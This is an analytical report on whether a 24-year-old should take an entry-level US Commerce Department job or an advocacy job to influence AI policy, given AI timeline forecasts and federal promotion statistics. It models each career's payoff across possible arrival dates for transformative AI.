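# Whether government policy careers pay off before transformative AI arrives

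## The question and the facts it rests on

Suppose in December 2026 a 24-year-old American wants to influence how the United States governs artificial intelligence, and has two job offers. One is an entry-level analyst job at the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on advanced AI chips. The other is at a small advocacy group in Washington, where a memo might reach a senator's staff within weeks. The Commerce job could lead to far more authority, but only after years of promotions, and many forecasts now put the arrival of civilisation-changing AI within those years.

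The policy ladder is the usual sequence of government posts, from entry level to senior decision-making. People have a good reason to climb it because the US federal government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers, therefore describes the government as probably the most consequential regulator of AI in the world. The guide also warns that the path to influence is long.

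Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives as examples AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because crossing it is likely to disrupt any plan that comes to fruition afterwards. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for transformative AI, or for a stated milestone on the way to it. These probabilities spread over many years, but people tend to quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not.

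Career capital is anything that increases a person's later influence, such as skills, contacts, credentials and reputation. It makes up much of the benefit of a junior job. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* suggests that people under 24 should typically focus on building career capital, people over 30 should typically focus on using what they have, and those from 25 to 30 could go either way, which leaves out people who are 24.

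### Routes into the US government

Career civil servants are nonpartisan employees who stay when administrations change. They mostly carry out policy, and their top rank is the Senior Executive Service, just below the political appointees. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job to gain influence on AI policy, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior post. It makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior or bring a lot of career capital from elsewhere. That advice counts against the Commerce offer. But the organisation's other guide lists entry-level government jobs among the ways to build policy skills, so the job may still be a good place to learn even if it brings influence slowly.

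Political appointees are chosen by the administration in power and usually leave with it. They shape strategy, which gives them more influence than most civil servants. Almost all need ties to the president's party, and a past donation to the other party can rule out a candidate. The White House offices closest to AI policy are the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Office of Management and Budget and the National Security Council. Jobs there are among the hardest to get and often go to people with long-standing relationships in government.

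A policy career can also start in Congress. Members hire personal staff, who cover several policy areas and handle everything from scheduling to constituents' problems, while committees hire specialists, who do more of the drafting of laws. A common path is to work for a member who is active on AI and then move to a committee. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan, and staff of the majority party generally get more done, so one election can change how much a staffer can accomplish. Working on a winning candidate's campaign is one way to get hired.

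A policy fellowship funds a newcomer to work in a government office or think tank, usually for one or two years. Fellows get training, mentoring, a network and first-hand experience, and 80,000 Hours counts fellowships among the best ways into policy work. Some accept new graduates, but many require an advanced degree. When the fellowship ends, the fellow needs to find a permanent job by one of the other routes.

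Lateral entry means joining government at a middle or senior level from industry, research or advocacy. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Less eminent people also enter the bureaucracy at a higher level with law degrees, policy master's degrees or relevant PhDs, and a record of work on AI often counts for more than a generic policy background. Many people also move back and forth between government and contractors such as RAND, a research organisation that does analysis for federal agencies. Taking the advocacy job therefore need not rule out government, since a few years in it might let someone enter at a higher level later.

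Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and many intelligence and defence posts also require a security clearance. Getting a clearance can take many months, a delay that matters more the sooner one expects transformative AI to arrive.

### When forecasters expect it

Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are often forecasting different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates, including when some AI system has a given capability, when a given effect occurs in the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A person planning a policy career should probably care most about the point of no return, but most published forecasts are about capabilities.

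The milestone that has moved most in recent forecasts is automated AI research, the point at which AI systems can do the research and development of better AI without people. Such systems could speed up the building of their own successors, so transformative AI might follow quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of full automation at roughly 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, as Trevor Levin reports in *Timelines to what?*

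Those dates predate a report that changed many people's minds. On 5 November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check most of the basis for these estimates because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

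The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted most sharply. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave even odds at the time that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought this would probably happen during 2027, as they reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote in haste and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their simple extrapolations of current trends put the Superhuman AI Researcher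 between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Others moved in the same direction, though not all as far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Christiano told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is still among the forecasters who expect slower progress, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Even so, he gives about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress produces systems more competent than any human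 expert before 2029, compared with Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50%, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) need more care because the term covers different standards. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg gave this a 50% chance by 2028. Full AGI, which as Legg defines it includes feats like devising new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Legg's forecast is therefore compatible with transformative AI in the early 2030s. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, meaning human-level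 cognition across a broad range of abilities.

Ord forecasts transformative AI itself, with a median of 2038. The 80% interval is more informative than the median. It runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026, with about a one in five chance of arrival in the first five years. Ord argues that when informed people continue to disagree this much, everyone should hold a similarly broad view, since a narrow one assumes that most of those people are wrong. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. Both the forecast and the interview came before METR's report.

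The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey taken in April and May. Its milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their dates include the time experts need to reach that agreement. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are forecasters with excellent records on geopolitical questions.

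Both medians assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median respondent in each group thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039. Removing the assumption gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. (This is a crude calculation, since it multiplies medians from different questions.)

There are reasons to give these late dates less weight. The panel's experts expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR had already measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies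 had been only a little too optimistic. These errors are a reason to suspect that a forecast for 2050 is also too slow, although an 18-month record can't show that it is wrong.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Age then of someone who turned 24 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | 25 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | 26 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028; 50% by March 2031 | 26; 29 |
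| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | 36 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 38 |
| Superforecasters | AI that outperforms top professionals | Median 2047, if before 2100 | 45 |
| Experts | AI that outperforms top professionals | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 48 |

Some of the shortest forecasts, those by Lifland and colleagues, are conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development. This condition matters especially for policy careers because officials are among the few people who could impose such a slowdown. If they did, transformative AI would arrive later, and a policy career would have more time to prove worthwhile.

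### What the answer depends on

The choice between the two jobs depends on both when transformative AI arrives and how long each job takes to lead to influence. That time may differ by many years between a committee staffer and a civil servant who starts at the bottom. Luck can shorten it, because a policy window (a short period in which a previously blocked policy can pass) sometimes gives a junior official unusual influence.

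Important decisions about AI may also come years after a capability arrives. Decision importance is the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in a given period. According to Levin, Greenblatt's estimates put 40% of it after 2036, even though Greenblatt gives even odds to automated AI research by early 2031. On those numbers, someone who reaches a senior post in 2037 would miss more than half of the consequential decisions but still be in time for the rest.

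Leverage is how much one person's work changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives at a given time. It may be higher if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later. Government's power also matters, because a senior official can do little if companies or the AI systems themselves make the important decisions by then. These quantities multiply, so if any one of them is near zero, the career is nearly worthless for this purpose.

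The government job also has to beat the best alternative, which for the 24-year-old is the advocacy job. That job offers quicker access but no formal authority. The comparison should include option value, the value of being able to change plans after learning more. An advocate can apply to government in 2029, and an analyst at Commerce can leave for an advocacy group, probably with a better understanding of how export controls work than most people already there.

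## The argument that the policy ladder is too slow

The case against the Commerce offer is mostly about timing. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Real influence over AI policy sits in senior government posts.
2. Reaching a senior post takes a decade or more.
3. Transformative AI may well arrive before then.
4. Influence gained after transformative AI arrives is worth little.

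If all four are true, someone who starts at the bottom today will probably miss the decisions that matter most and should look for something faster.

People usually make only parts of this argument. 80,000 Hours recommends the career, but its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised in 2023) lists among the arguments against it that "it can take a long time to climb the career ladder in government". The person also has to hold an influential position when the key decisions come up. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026) advises against paths with time-intensive prerequisites, such as PhDs, especially for readers who expect those decisions within a few years. In *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a LessWrong post, someone early in their career who is considering AI governance infers that short timelines favour the skills a person can use soonest.

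Ord's remark that plans maturing after transformative AI "are likely to be significantly disrupted" is the closest published statement to the premise about influence gained after it arrives. His claim is weaker than the premise, since a disrupted plan can still be worth something. Ord also lists climbing the ladder in government among the slow projects that can turn out to be very valuable.

### Why seniority matters and how long it takes

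80,000 Hours supported its focus on senior posts by dividing the discretionary federal budget by the number of people at each level. It got about $700,000 a year per federal employee, against $142 million per senior executive or political appointee. Dividing the same budget among fewer people always gives a bigger number, so the comparison shows less than it seems to. 80,000 Hours called the method very rough, but guessed that it understates the gap, since junior staff control much less than an equal share.

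A better reason to think that seniority matters is that members of the Senior Executive Service often report directly to Senate-confirmed agency leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026). But 80,000 Hours also found that most of the mid-level officials it spoke to, like the senior ones, could name a large positive effect they had had. It couldn't check their stories, but if even some are true, officials can have a large effect at a lower level than the first premise assumes.

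The evidence on speed is stronger, and for career civil servants "a decade or more" is too short an estimate. *Diversity in the Federal SES and Processes for Selecting New Executives* (2008), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that people joined the career Senior Executive Service at about age 50 on average and retired at about 60. At that average age, someone who turned 24 in 2026 would join in about 2052.

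Later data from the government's personnel agency, OPM, are similar. In its *Senior Executive Service Fiscal Year 2014*, a summary that runs to 2018, senior executives in 2018 had a median age of 55 and a median of 23.4 years of federal service. A quarter had less than 13.6 years. These figures include years served after promotion, so executives reached the senior ranks in less time than the figures suggest. They also include political appointees and people hired from outside, who probably make up much of that quarter.

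Political appointees tend to reach the Senior Executive Service younger than career members do. Government Executive's *How Old Is the Senior Executive Service?* (2015) reports that in September 2014, 126 of the service's 7,014 career members (1.8%) were under 40, compared with 166 of its 682 political appointees (24%). All four senior executives under 30 were political appointees. So a person in their twenties can reach this rank, but only through a political appointment, which depends on the right party winning and which 80,000 Hours describes as extremely competitive.

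Lateral entry is another way to skip part of the ladder. *Senior Executive Service Trends Over 25 Years*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, counts about 200 hires a year into career posts from outside government or from other types of job at other agencies. This route often saves a newcomer less time than it appears to, because an outsider also needs years to build a record that justifies a senior post.

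The people 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about how fast a talented entrant could rise. Some expected ambitious people working on AI policy to reach influential roles much sooner than usual. Others thought promotion takes longer in government than elsewhere because government is often less meritocratic. The 80,000 Hours announcement of the original article lists three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several other advisers among the article's sources, too few people to settle the question.

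### The chance of becoming senior at all

Many people who start on the ladder never reach the top, however long they wait. One estimate from 80,000 Hours uses what it called a very simplistic model, which assumes that only federal employees in Washington join the Senior Executive Service. In that model, those employees spend an average of 6% of their careers in the Service. Nobody spends a whole career at that rank, so the chance of ever reaching it must be higher than 6%.

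The article doesn't explain how it got 6%, and its own head counts imply a lower figure. It puts the Senior Executive Service at about 7,000 posts and federal employment in Washington at 370,000. If those numbers stay constant, the average employee spends 1.9% of a career (7,000/370,000) in that service. The 6% might come from a narrower count of employees, perhaps only those in professional jobs.

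We can use GAO's ages to turn either figure into a chance of promotion. Someone who works from 24 to 60 and joins the service at 50 spends 10 of 36 years in it, about 28% of a career. An average of 6% then implies about 22% of employees join the service, while an average of 1.9% implies about 7%. Both calculations assume everyone stays until 60, so the chance for a new entrant, who may quit, is lower.

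The other number is a 10% chance that a typical entrant reaches a senior role. 80,000 Hours assumed this figure to work out how many people should enter the field. It thought that at least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI, and it wanted someone with relevant expertise in each. With a 10% chance per entrant, 200 entrants would produce 20 senior people on average.

A statistics thesis at Duke University provides a check on the 10%. It followed a sample of career employees who had started between 1978 and 1997, and its chapter *Exploratory Data Analysis (EDA)* reports that 482 of 27,932, or 1.7%, reached the Senior Executive Service. The share was 4.6% among those with professional degrees or advanced certificates, and 15.7% among the 3.4% of the sample who had reached grade 15, the top of the main federal pay scale, by their tenth year.

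The sample does not represent new entrants. According to the chapter *Data*, it left out people with less than 15 years of service and people below grade 9 in their tenth year, which makes the promotion rate look too high. It also left out anyone promoted within ten years, and the records stop in 2011, when some of the employees could still have been promoted. Both limits make the rate look too low, as does counting employees nationwide when about 70% of career senior executives work in the Washington area. Still, 10% seems a reasonable guess for a strong candidate and a high one for a typical employee. 80,000 Hours thought its readers would do better than average, especially those from top law or policy schools, but said it had not collected data to support this.

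Neither number reflects when in a career the senior years come. These years average 6% of a career, but they tend to come late, since about three-quarters of the senior executives serving in 2018 were around 50 or older. The omission was easier to excuse in 2019, because a footnote in the article cites a median expert estimate of 122 years until AI automates all human jobs.

Most senior posts also have nothing to do with AI, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged. Commerce had 421 senior executives in 2018, but the department also runs the census and the weather service. However, the 6% model excludes senior congressional staff and political appointees outside the Senior Executive Service, some of whom have a lot of influence over AI policy.

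The service has changed since 80,000 Hours built the model. Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* reports that the number of career senior executives fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026. Over the same period, political appointees rose to 11.7% of filled posts, the highest share since at least 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service, the personnel agency has also told agencies to let political appointees fill some posts previously reserved for career staff, such as chief information officer. The vacancies could speed up promotion if a later administration refills them with career staff, but otherwise the slow route leads to fewer jobs than it used to.

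### The chance of arriving in time

Combining the odds of promotion with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive gives a rough test of the argument. Suppose a newcomer starts in January 2027, needs ten years to become senior and has a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance of becoming senior before transformative AI arrives is then 10% times the chance that it arrives after January 2037, provided the newcomer's success and the arrival date are independent.

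Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Ord splits his forecast by presidential term. As of March 2026, it gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, which ends in January 2037, and 24% later. The probability that the newcomer becomes senior in time is therefore 0.24 × 0.10, or 2.4%.

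Ord's own distribution gives the newcomer much better odds. Its median is 2038, shortly after the newcomer's promotion, so the chance of being in time is a little over half. Fitting a smooth curve through the points that Ord gives yields about 55%, for a combined chance of 5.5%.

The table repeats the sum for a newcomer who reaches the Senior Executive Service at 50, in 2052. It also includes the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and an update for Kokotajlo, which uses the more recent estimate of over 50% before 2029 and scales down the later terms in proportion. The milestones differ, and the figures for 2052 are cruder than the rest.

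| Forecast | In time if senior by January 2037 | Senior and in time | In time if senior by 2052 | Senior and in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, updated | At most 17% | At most 1.7% | At most 7% | At most 0.7% |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 24% | 2.4% | About 10% | About 1% |
| Ord | About 55% | About 5.5% | About a third | About 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | About 80% | About 8% | Just under 60% | Just under 6% |

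These results are pessimistic mostly because promotion is unlikely. Kokotajlo's March forecast reduces the newcomer's chances to about a quarter and Ord's leaves more than half, while the 10% chance of promotion reduces them to a tenth. Anyone who wanted a senior post for reasons unrelated to AI would face the same odds of promotion. 80,000 Hours accepted those odds from the start and called the career high-risk and high-reward.

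The chance of being in time depends heavily, however, on the length of the climb. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a newcomer who needs six years instead of ten has a 37% chance, and one who needs only two has a 72% chance. Someone who shares those timelines should therefore be willing to give up a lot of eventual authority to get some influence before 2029.

The sum overstates the value of a policy career by counting the newcomer as in time even if transformative AI arrives a month after the promotion, when a new senior official would barely have learned the job. But it also leaves out anything the person does during the first ten years, which understates the career's value.

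It is also doubtful that the speed of promotion is independent of when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives late because governments slowed it down, they probably hired many people to do so, and AI specialists may have been promoted quickly. If it arrives late because progress stalled, AI could become a neglected policy area with few senior posts. These effects are opposed, and nobody knows which is larger.

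A group of entrants also shares a risk, because transformative AI arrives on the same date for all of them. On Kokotajlo's March figures, 200 entrants would produce an average of about five senior people in time. But if they all need ten years, there is a 24% chance that about 20 of them are in place when transformative AI arrives and a 76% chance that none are. Having some of them work on faster projects reduces that risk, whereas sending more people up the same ladder does not.

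### Which premises the replies attack

Some defenders of policy careers deny that only people in senior posts have influence. They point to newcomers who shaped policy in their first years, or who were in the right office when a crisis made policy change possible. 80,000 Hours makes a version of this point when it advises people to build technical expertise, because often few experts are involved when policymakers start to act on a technical issue. People who recommend congressional jobs, political appointments or lateral entry can accept that seniority matters but deny that it takes a decade to reach.

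Ord accepts that transformative AI may arrive before work that is slow to pay off does so, but denies that this is enough reason to avoid such work. A project that takes five years to pay off keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one in five chance that it comes too late. Ord guesses that if an option would be a person's best before allowing for AI timelines, and takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages but rejected blanket advice to do only work that pays off soon. To answer the question fully, a person has to weight each possible arrival date by how much they could achieve if AI came then.

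The argument assumes that later influence is worth little. This conflicts with Greenblatt's estimate of how much less important decisions become after 2036, provided that governments still make the decisions by then.

Other replies question the conclusion rather than the premises. A junior job can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to a senior one, because people can apply what they learn there to other work. 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape* acknowledges that some early jobs involve a lot of answering phones, but argues that the contacts, credentials and tacit knowledge they provide can speed up a career more than an AI-focused job that lacks them. The advocacy job also has a low chance of influencing policy, since a memo can reach a senator's staff quickly and still change nothing.

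## Calculating the payoff across possible arrival dates

The chance of becoming senior in time leaves out whatever a person achieves before the promotion, and whatever they might still achieve after transformative AI arrives. A fuller calculation divides the future into periods and adds up what the person contributes in each one:

**payoff = sum over periods of (decision importance × leverage × influence)**

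Influence here means how much say a person's job gives them over AI policy in that period. It falls if their employer no longer has much control over events. Influence has no natural unit, so the 24-year-old can set the influence of a new analyst at Commerce to 1 and rate every other job relative to it. The resulting totals are useful only for comparing one career with another.

The formula counts only the influence people have when decisions are made. If an analyst helps write an export rule in 2028 and the rule still binds companies in 2033, the analyst gets no credit for its effect in 2033. The formula therefore undervalues early work.

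### A two-year master's degree

*Timelines to what?* (Trevor Levin, June 2026) works through an example in which someone can take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's in public policy. The example assumes that the degree makes each later year of work 40% more valuable until the end of 2036, after which the rest of the person's CV matters more. It also assumes that the two years of study have no value in themselves and that the person's influence is otherwise constant.

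Suppose this person plans as if transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033. If they start work immediately, they have seven years. If they get the degree first, they have five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, which also totals seven. But under this assumption, work in 2033 is certain to count and work in 2034 is worthless. When Levin uses a probability distribution over arrival dates instead, getting the degree is worth slightly more than starting immediately.

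Whether it stays ahead depends on the distribution. The degree gives up 2027 and 2028 in exchange for 40% more in the following eight years, so it is worth taking only if those eight years together carry more than 2.5 times the weight of the first two. One way to set the weights is to use the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived. On Ord's forecast the ratio is then about 3, and the degree wins by roughly 8.0 effective years to 7.6. On Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026 the ratio is about 2, and the degree loses by 4.8 to 5.1. (Both results are approximate, since they assume that the risk is spread smoothly within each presidential term.)

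Weights of this kind are based on the assumption that work stops mattering on the day transformative AI arrives, which Levin thinks is a mistake. Some of the most important decisions have probably been made already, and others will come shortly before or after the first AI that could plausibly cause human extinction. If humanity gets through that period, people will still have to decide what to do with AI's capabilities. Levin therefore weights each period by how important its decisions are, using figures that Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later.

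With these weights, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The 40% of decision importance that falls after 2036 adds the same amount to both scores, so it is left out. Levin calls this a more decisive win for the degree than the previous one, but a small shift in the weights would still reverse it. If 18% of decision importance fell before 2029 instead of 15%, with the extra three points taken from 2029–36, the degree would score about 59 and starting work immediately would still score 60.

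Leverage makes a much bigger difference. Levin multiplies the importance of the years before 2029 by 3 and the importance of the years after 2036 by a third, leaving the years between unchanged. He takes his reasons from Greenblatt, who argues that the field is still small and that it is easier to aim work at a situation that is close. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights for the four periods are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree now loses by about 60 to 87. Levin is on leave from a master's degree and says he probably won't go back.

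This conclusion holds even if the multiplier is well below 3. If *m* is the multiplier for the years before 2029, starting work immediately scores 15*m* + 45 before rescaling and the degree scores 63, so the two are equal when *m* is 1.2. Anyone who accepts the rest of the example and thinks that work before 2029 counts for even a quarter more than work in the following eight years would therefore do better to skip the degree. At a multiplier of 3, the degree would break even if it doubled the student's yearly impact, or if the student kept working during the course at 60% of their normal impact.

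However, Levin applies the multiplier to everything that happens before 2029, even though the arguments for it are about worlds in which transformative AI arrives soon. If AI arrives in 2036, work done in 2028 will have come early in a long timeline, with plenty of time left for other people to join in. If half of the importance before 2029 belongs to worlds with short timelines and gets the multiplier of 3, while the other half gets 1, the average is 2, which is still well above 1.2.

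A more serious weakness is the assumption that influence stays constant. People work their way up in policy because they expect their influence to grow. Suppose it doubles each period, from 1 before 2029 to 2 in 2029–32 and 4 in 2033–36, and the degree still adds 40% to the last two figures. The graduate then gives up less by missing the first two years, because a newcomer would have had little influence in that time. With Levin's leverage multipliers, the degree now wins narrowly, by 1.74 to 1.68. The multiplier at which the two options break even rises from 1.2 to about 3.5.

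That result assumes that graduates who start work in 2029 enter at the same level as people who have been working since 2027. If they start at the bottom, their influence is 1.4 in 2029–32 and 2.8 in 2033–36, and the degree has the lower payoff, at 0.87 against 1.68. So the level at which employers hire graduates matters about as much as when AI arrives. Someone considering a master's could learn a lot by asking which jobs last year's graduates got.

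### The analyst and the advocate

We can use the same weights to compare the two jobs introduced at the start of the report. The next table uses illustrative influence figures. The Commerce analyst's influence grows slowly, then jumps sharply after 2036, while the advocate's stays at 4.

| Period | Decision importance | Importance adjusted for leverage | Analyst's influence | Advocate's influence |
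|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 1 | 4 |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 24% | 2 | 4 |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 19% | 4 | 4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 20 | 4 |
| **Payoff on importance alone** | | | **9.45** | **4** |
| **Payoff with leverage** | | | **4.28** | **4** |

On importance alone, the government career scores more than twice as high as the alternative. Accounting for leverage removes nearly all of that advantage. In both cases, most of the analyst's payoff comes from the last period, with 8 of 9.45 points without leverage and 2.6 of 4.28 with it.

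If work after 2036 has no value, the government career loses 1.45 to 2.4 on importance alone and 1.68 to 3.48 with leverage. With leverage included, a much smaller discount is enough to put the analyst behind: work after 2036 has to lose more than about 13% of its value for both people. Without leverage, it would have to lose more than 85%.

The figure of 20 may also be too high as an average, because most people who start on the ladder never reach a senior post. Suppose 20 is the influence of someone who does reach one, one entrant in ten succeeds, and the rest stay at 4. The average influence after 2036 is then 5.6, and the analyst loses by 3.69 to 4 on importance alone and by 2.41 to 4 with leverage included.

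For the average to be 20 at those odds, a senior official would need about 164 times the influence of a new analyst. That ratio isn't absurd, since a rough budget comparison by 80,000 Hours allots each senior official about 200 times as much money as the average federal employee. A reader who accepts a ratio that large can keep the average of 20. If a senior official matters perhaps 10 or 20 times as much as a newcomer, the advocacy job is better on these numbers, even without leverage.

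The assumed timing also favors the analyst. Reaching an influence of 20 immediately after 2036 means holding a senior post at about 34, whereas people have typically joined the career Senior Executive Service at around 50. If half of the importance after 2036 has passed before the promotion, and the analyst's influence stays at 4 until then, the government career still scores higher on importance alone (6.25 to 4) but lower once leverage is included (3.24 to 4).

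The advocate's 4 still assumes that a newcomer at a small group has four times the influence of a new analyst from the first day, which nobody has measured, and that the group will still exist in the 2040s. If the advocate's influence is really 2, the analyst's original figures come out clearly ahead, even with leverage. The table also assumes that neither person changes jobs.

### What a year of delay costs

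Before these models, people often asked the narrower question of how much of a career's impact someone loses by starting a year later. In a footnote to the forum post *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, Levin (writing as tlevin, 2022) estimated that a year's delay would reduce the lifetime impact of a policy career by 10–20%. The estimate assumed that AI would arrive in about 20 years and that a person would get about four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling their impact.

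The loss is so large because someone who starts a year late spends one year less at the highest level. Suppose the person spends four years at each of five levels, with a yearly impact of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, for a lifetime total of 484. Starting a year late removes one year at 81, or 17% of the total.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented on tlevin's post on 2 July 2022 that the estimate treats arrival in 20 years as certain. Twenty years was only most people's median estimate, he wrote, which left a 50% chance that AI would arrive later, when someone in a policy career would be most productive. Todd suggested instead using a hazard rate, a fixed chance each year that AI arrives and makes all later work irrelevant. A rate of about 3.5% a year gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years, and about 6.5% gives a 50% chance within 10.

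Todd then assumed a 5% annual hazard and productivity that grows by 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, which takes about 18 years. Under these assumptions, a year's delay reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%. Most of this loss comes from the hazard, since each piece of work happens a year later, which adds another 5% chance that AI arrives first. The rest probably comes from losing a year of peak productivity before retirement. With a 40-year career, the loss is 6.8%. Todd concluded that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes a person about 7% more productive afterwards, which he thought might be quite achievable.

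Levin welcomed the correction. He had noticed the flaw, but his own attempt to model it had produced values that made no sense. But he objected that a constant hazard was too simple, because most people at the time expected the risk to be low in the 2020s and higher in the 2030s. Todd tried a hazard of 2% for ten years and 7% after that, and the loss from delay rose to about 8%.

Many forecasters now expect the opposite pattern, with a high yearly chance of transformative AI over the next few years and a lower one afterwards if it hasn't arrived. In Todd's model, this pattern reduces the loss from delay. If the yearly chance is 15% for five years and 3% after that, AI has a 56% chance of arriving within five years, yet starting a year late reduces expected impact over a 40-year career by only about 5.6%. In a career where impact rises steeply with seniority, people achieve little in their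 first five years, so they lose little by starting late if AI arrives in that time. Delay matters mainly if AI arrives later, when the yearly chance is low.

This seems to contradict Levin's 2026 result, in which two years of study are a serious mistake. The two calculations differ because Todd assumes that productivity grows a hundredfold and that all work before AI is equally valuable for a given level of productivity, while Levin keeps influence constant and triples the value of work before 2029. Levin's result is therefore more relevant to someone who expects to have real influence in their first job. Todd's is more relevant to someone who would spend their first few years mostly learning the job, although a small percentage loss is not very reassuring if AI arrives before the career has achieved anything.

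Alex Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours but speaking for himself, applied similar reasoning to a longer delay in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He used a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus with a median AGI date of July 2027. It gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding that 9%, a person who waited six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of the value of their career. The delay would be worthwhile if it made them a little more than twice as effective.

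Lawsen's calculation deliberately assumed that work after AGI is worthless, which he thought very unlikely. He also thought people should trust forecasts like this one less, and so spread their probabilities more widely, and that a person's suitability for a particular PhD could easily matter more than a factor of two. Students also publish research during a PhD, so the six years aren't only a delay, and some careers require the degree.

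Tristan Cook replied that this doesn't show that timelines are unimportant. When forecasts move earlier, fewer people should do PhDs, so each applicant should need a stronger personal reason to start one. Cook is right, since the 45% in Lawsen's sum would be much lower on a forecast that put nearly all the probability before 2029.

Todd objected to a different part of the calculation, the assumption that a year of work before AGI is equally valuable whenever it happens. He estimated that, all else being equal, an extra year of work in 2023 could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in 2033, mainly because the field was growing quickly. Someone who thought short, medium and long timelines were equally likely might then want to divide their effort 70%, 15% and 15%. That division implies that effort aimed at short timelines is worth nearly five times as much as effort aimed at medium ones.

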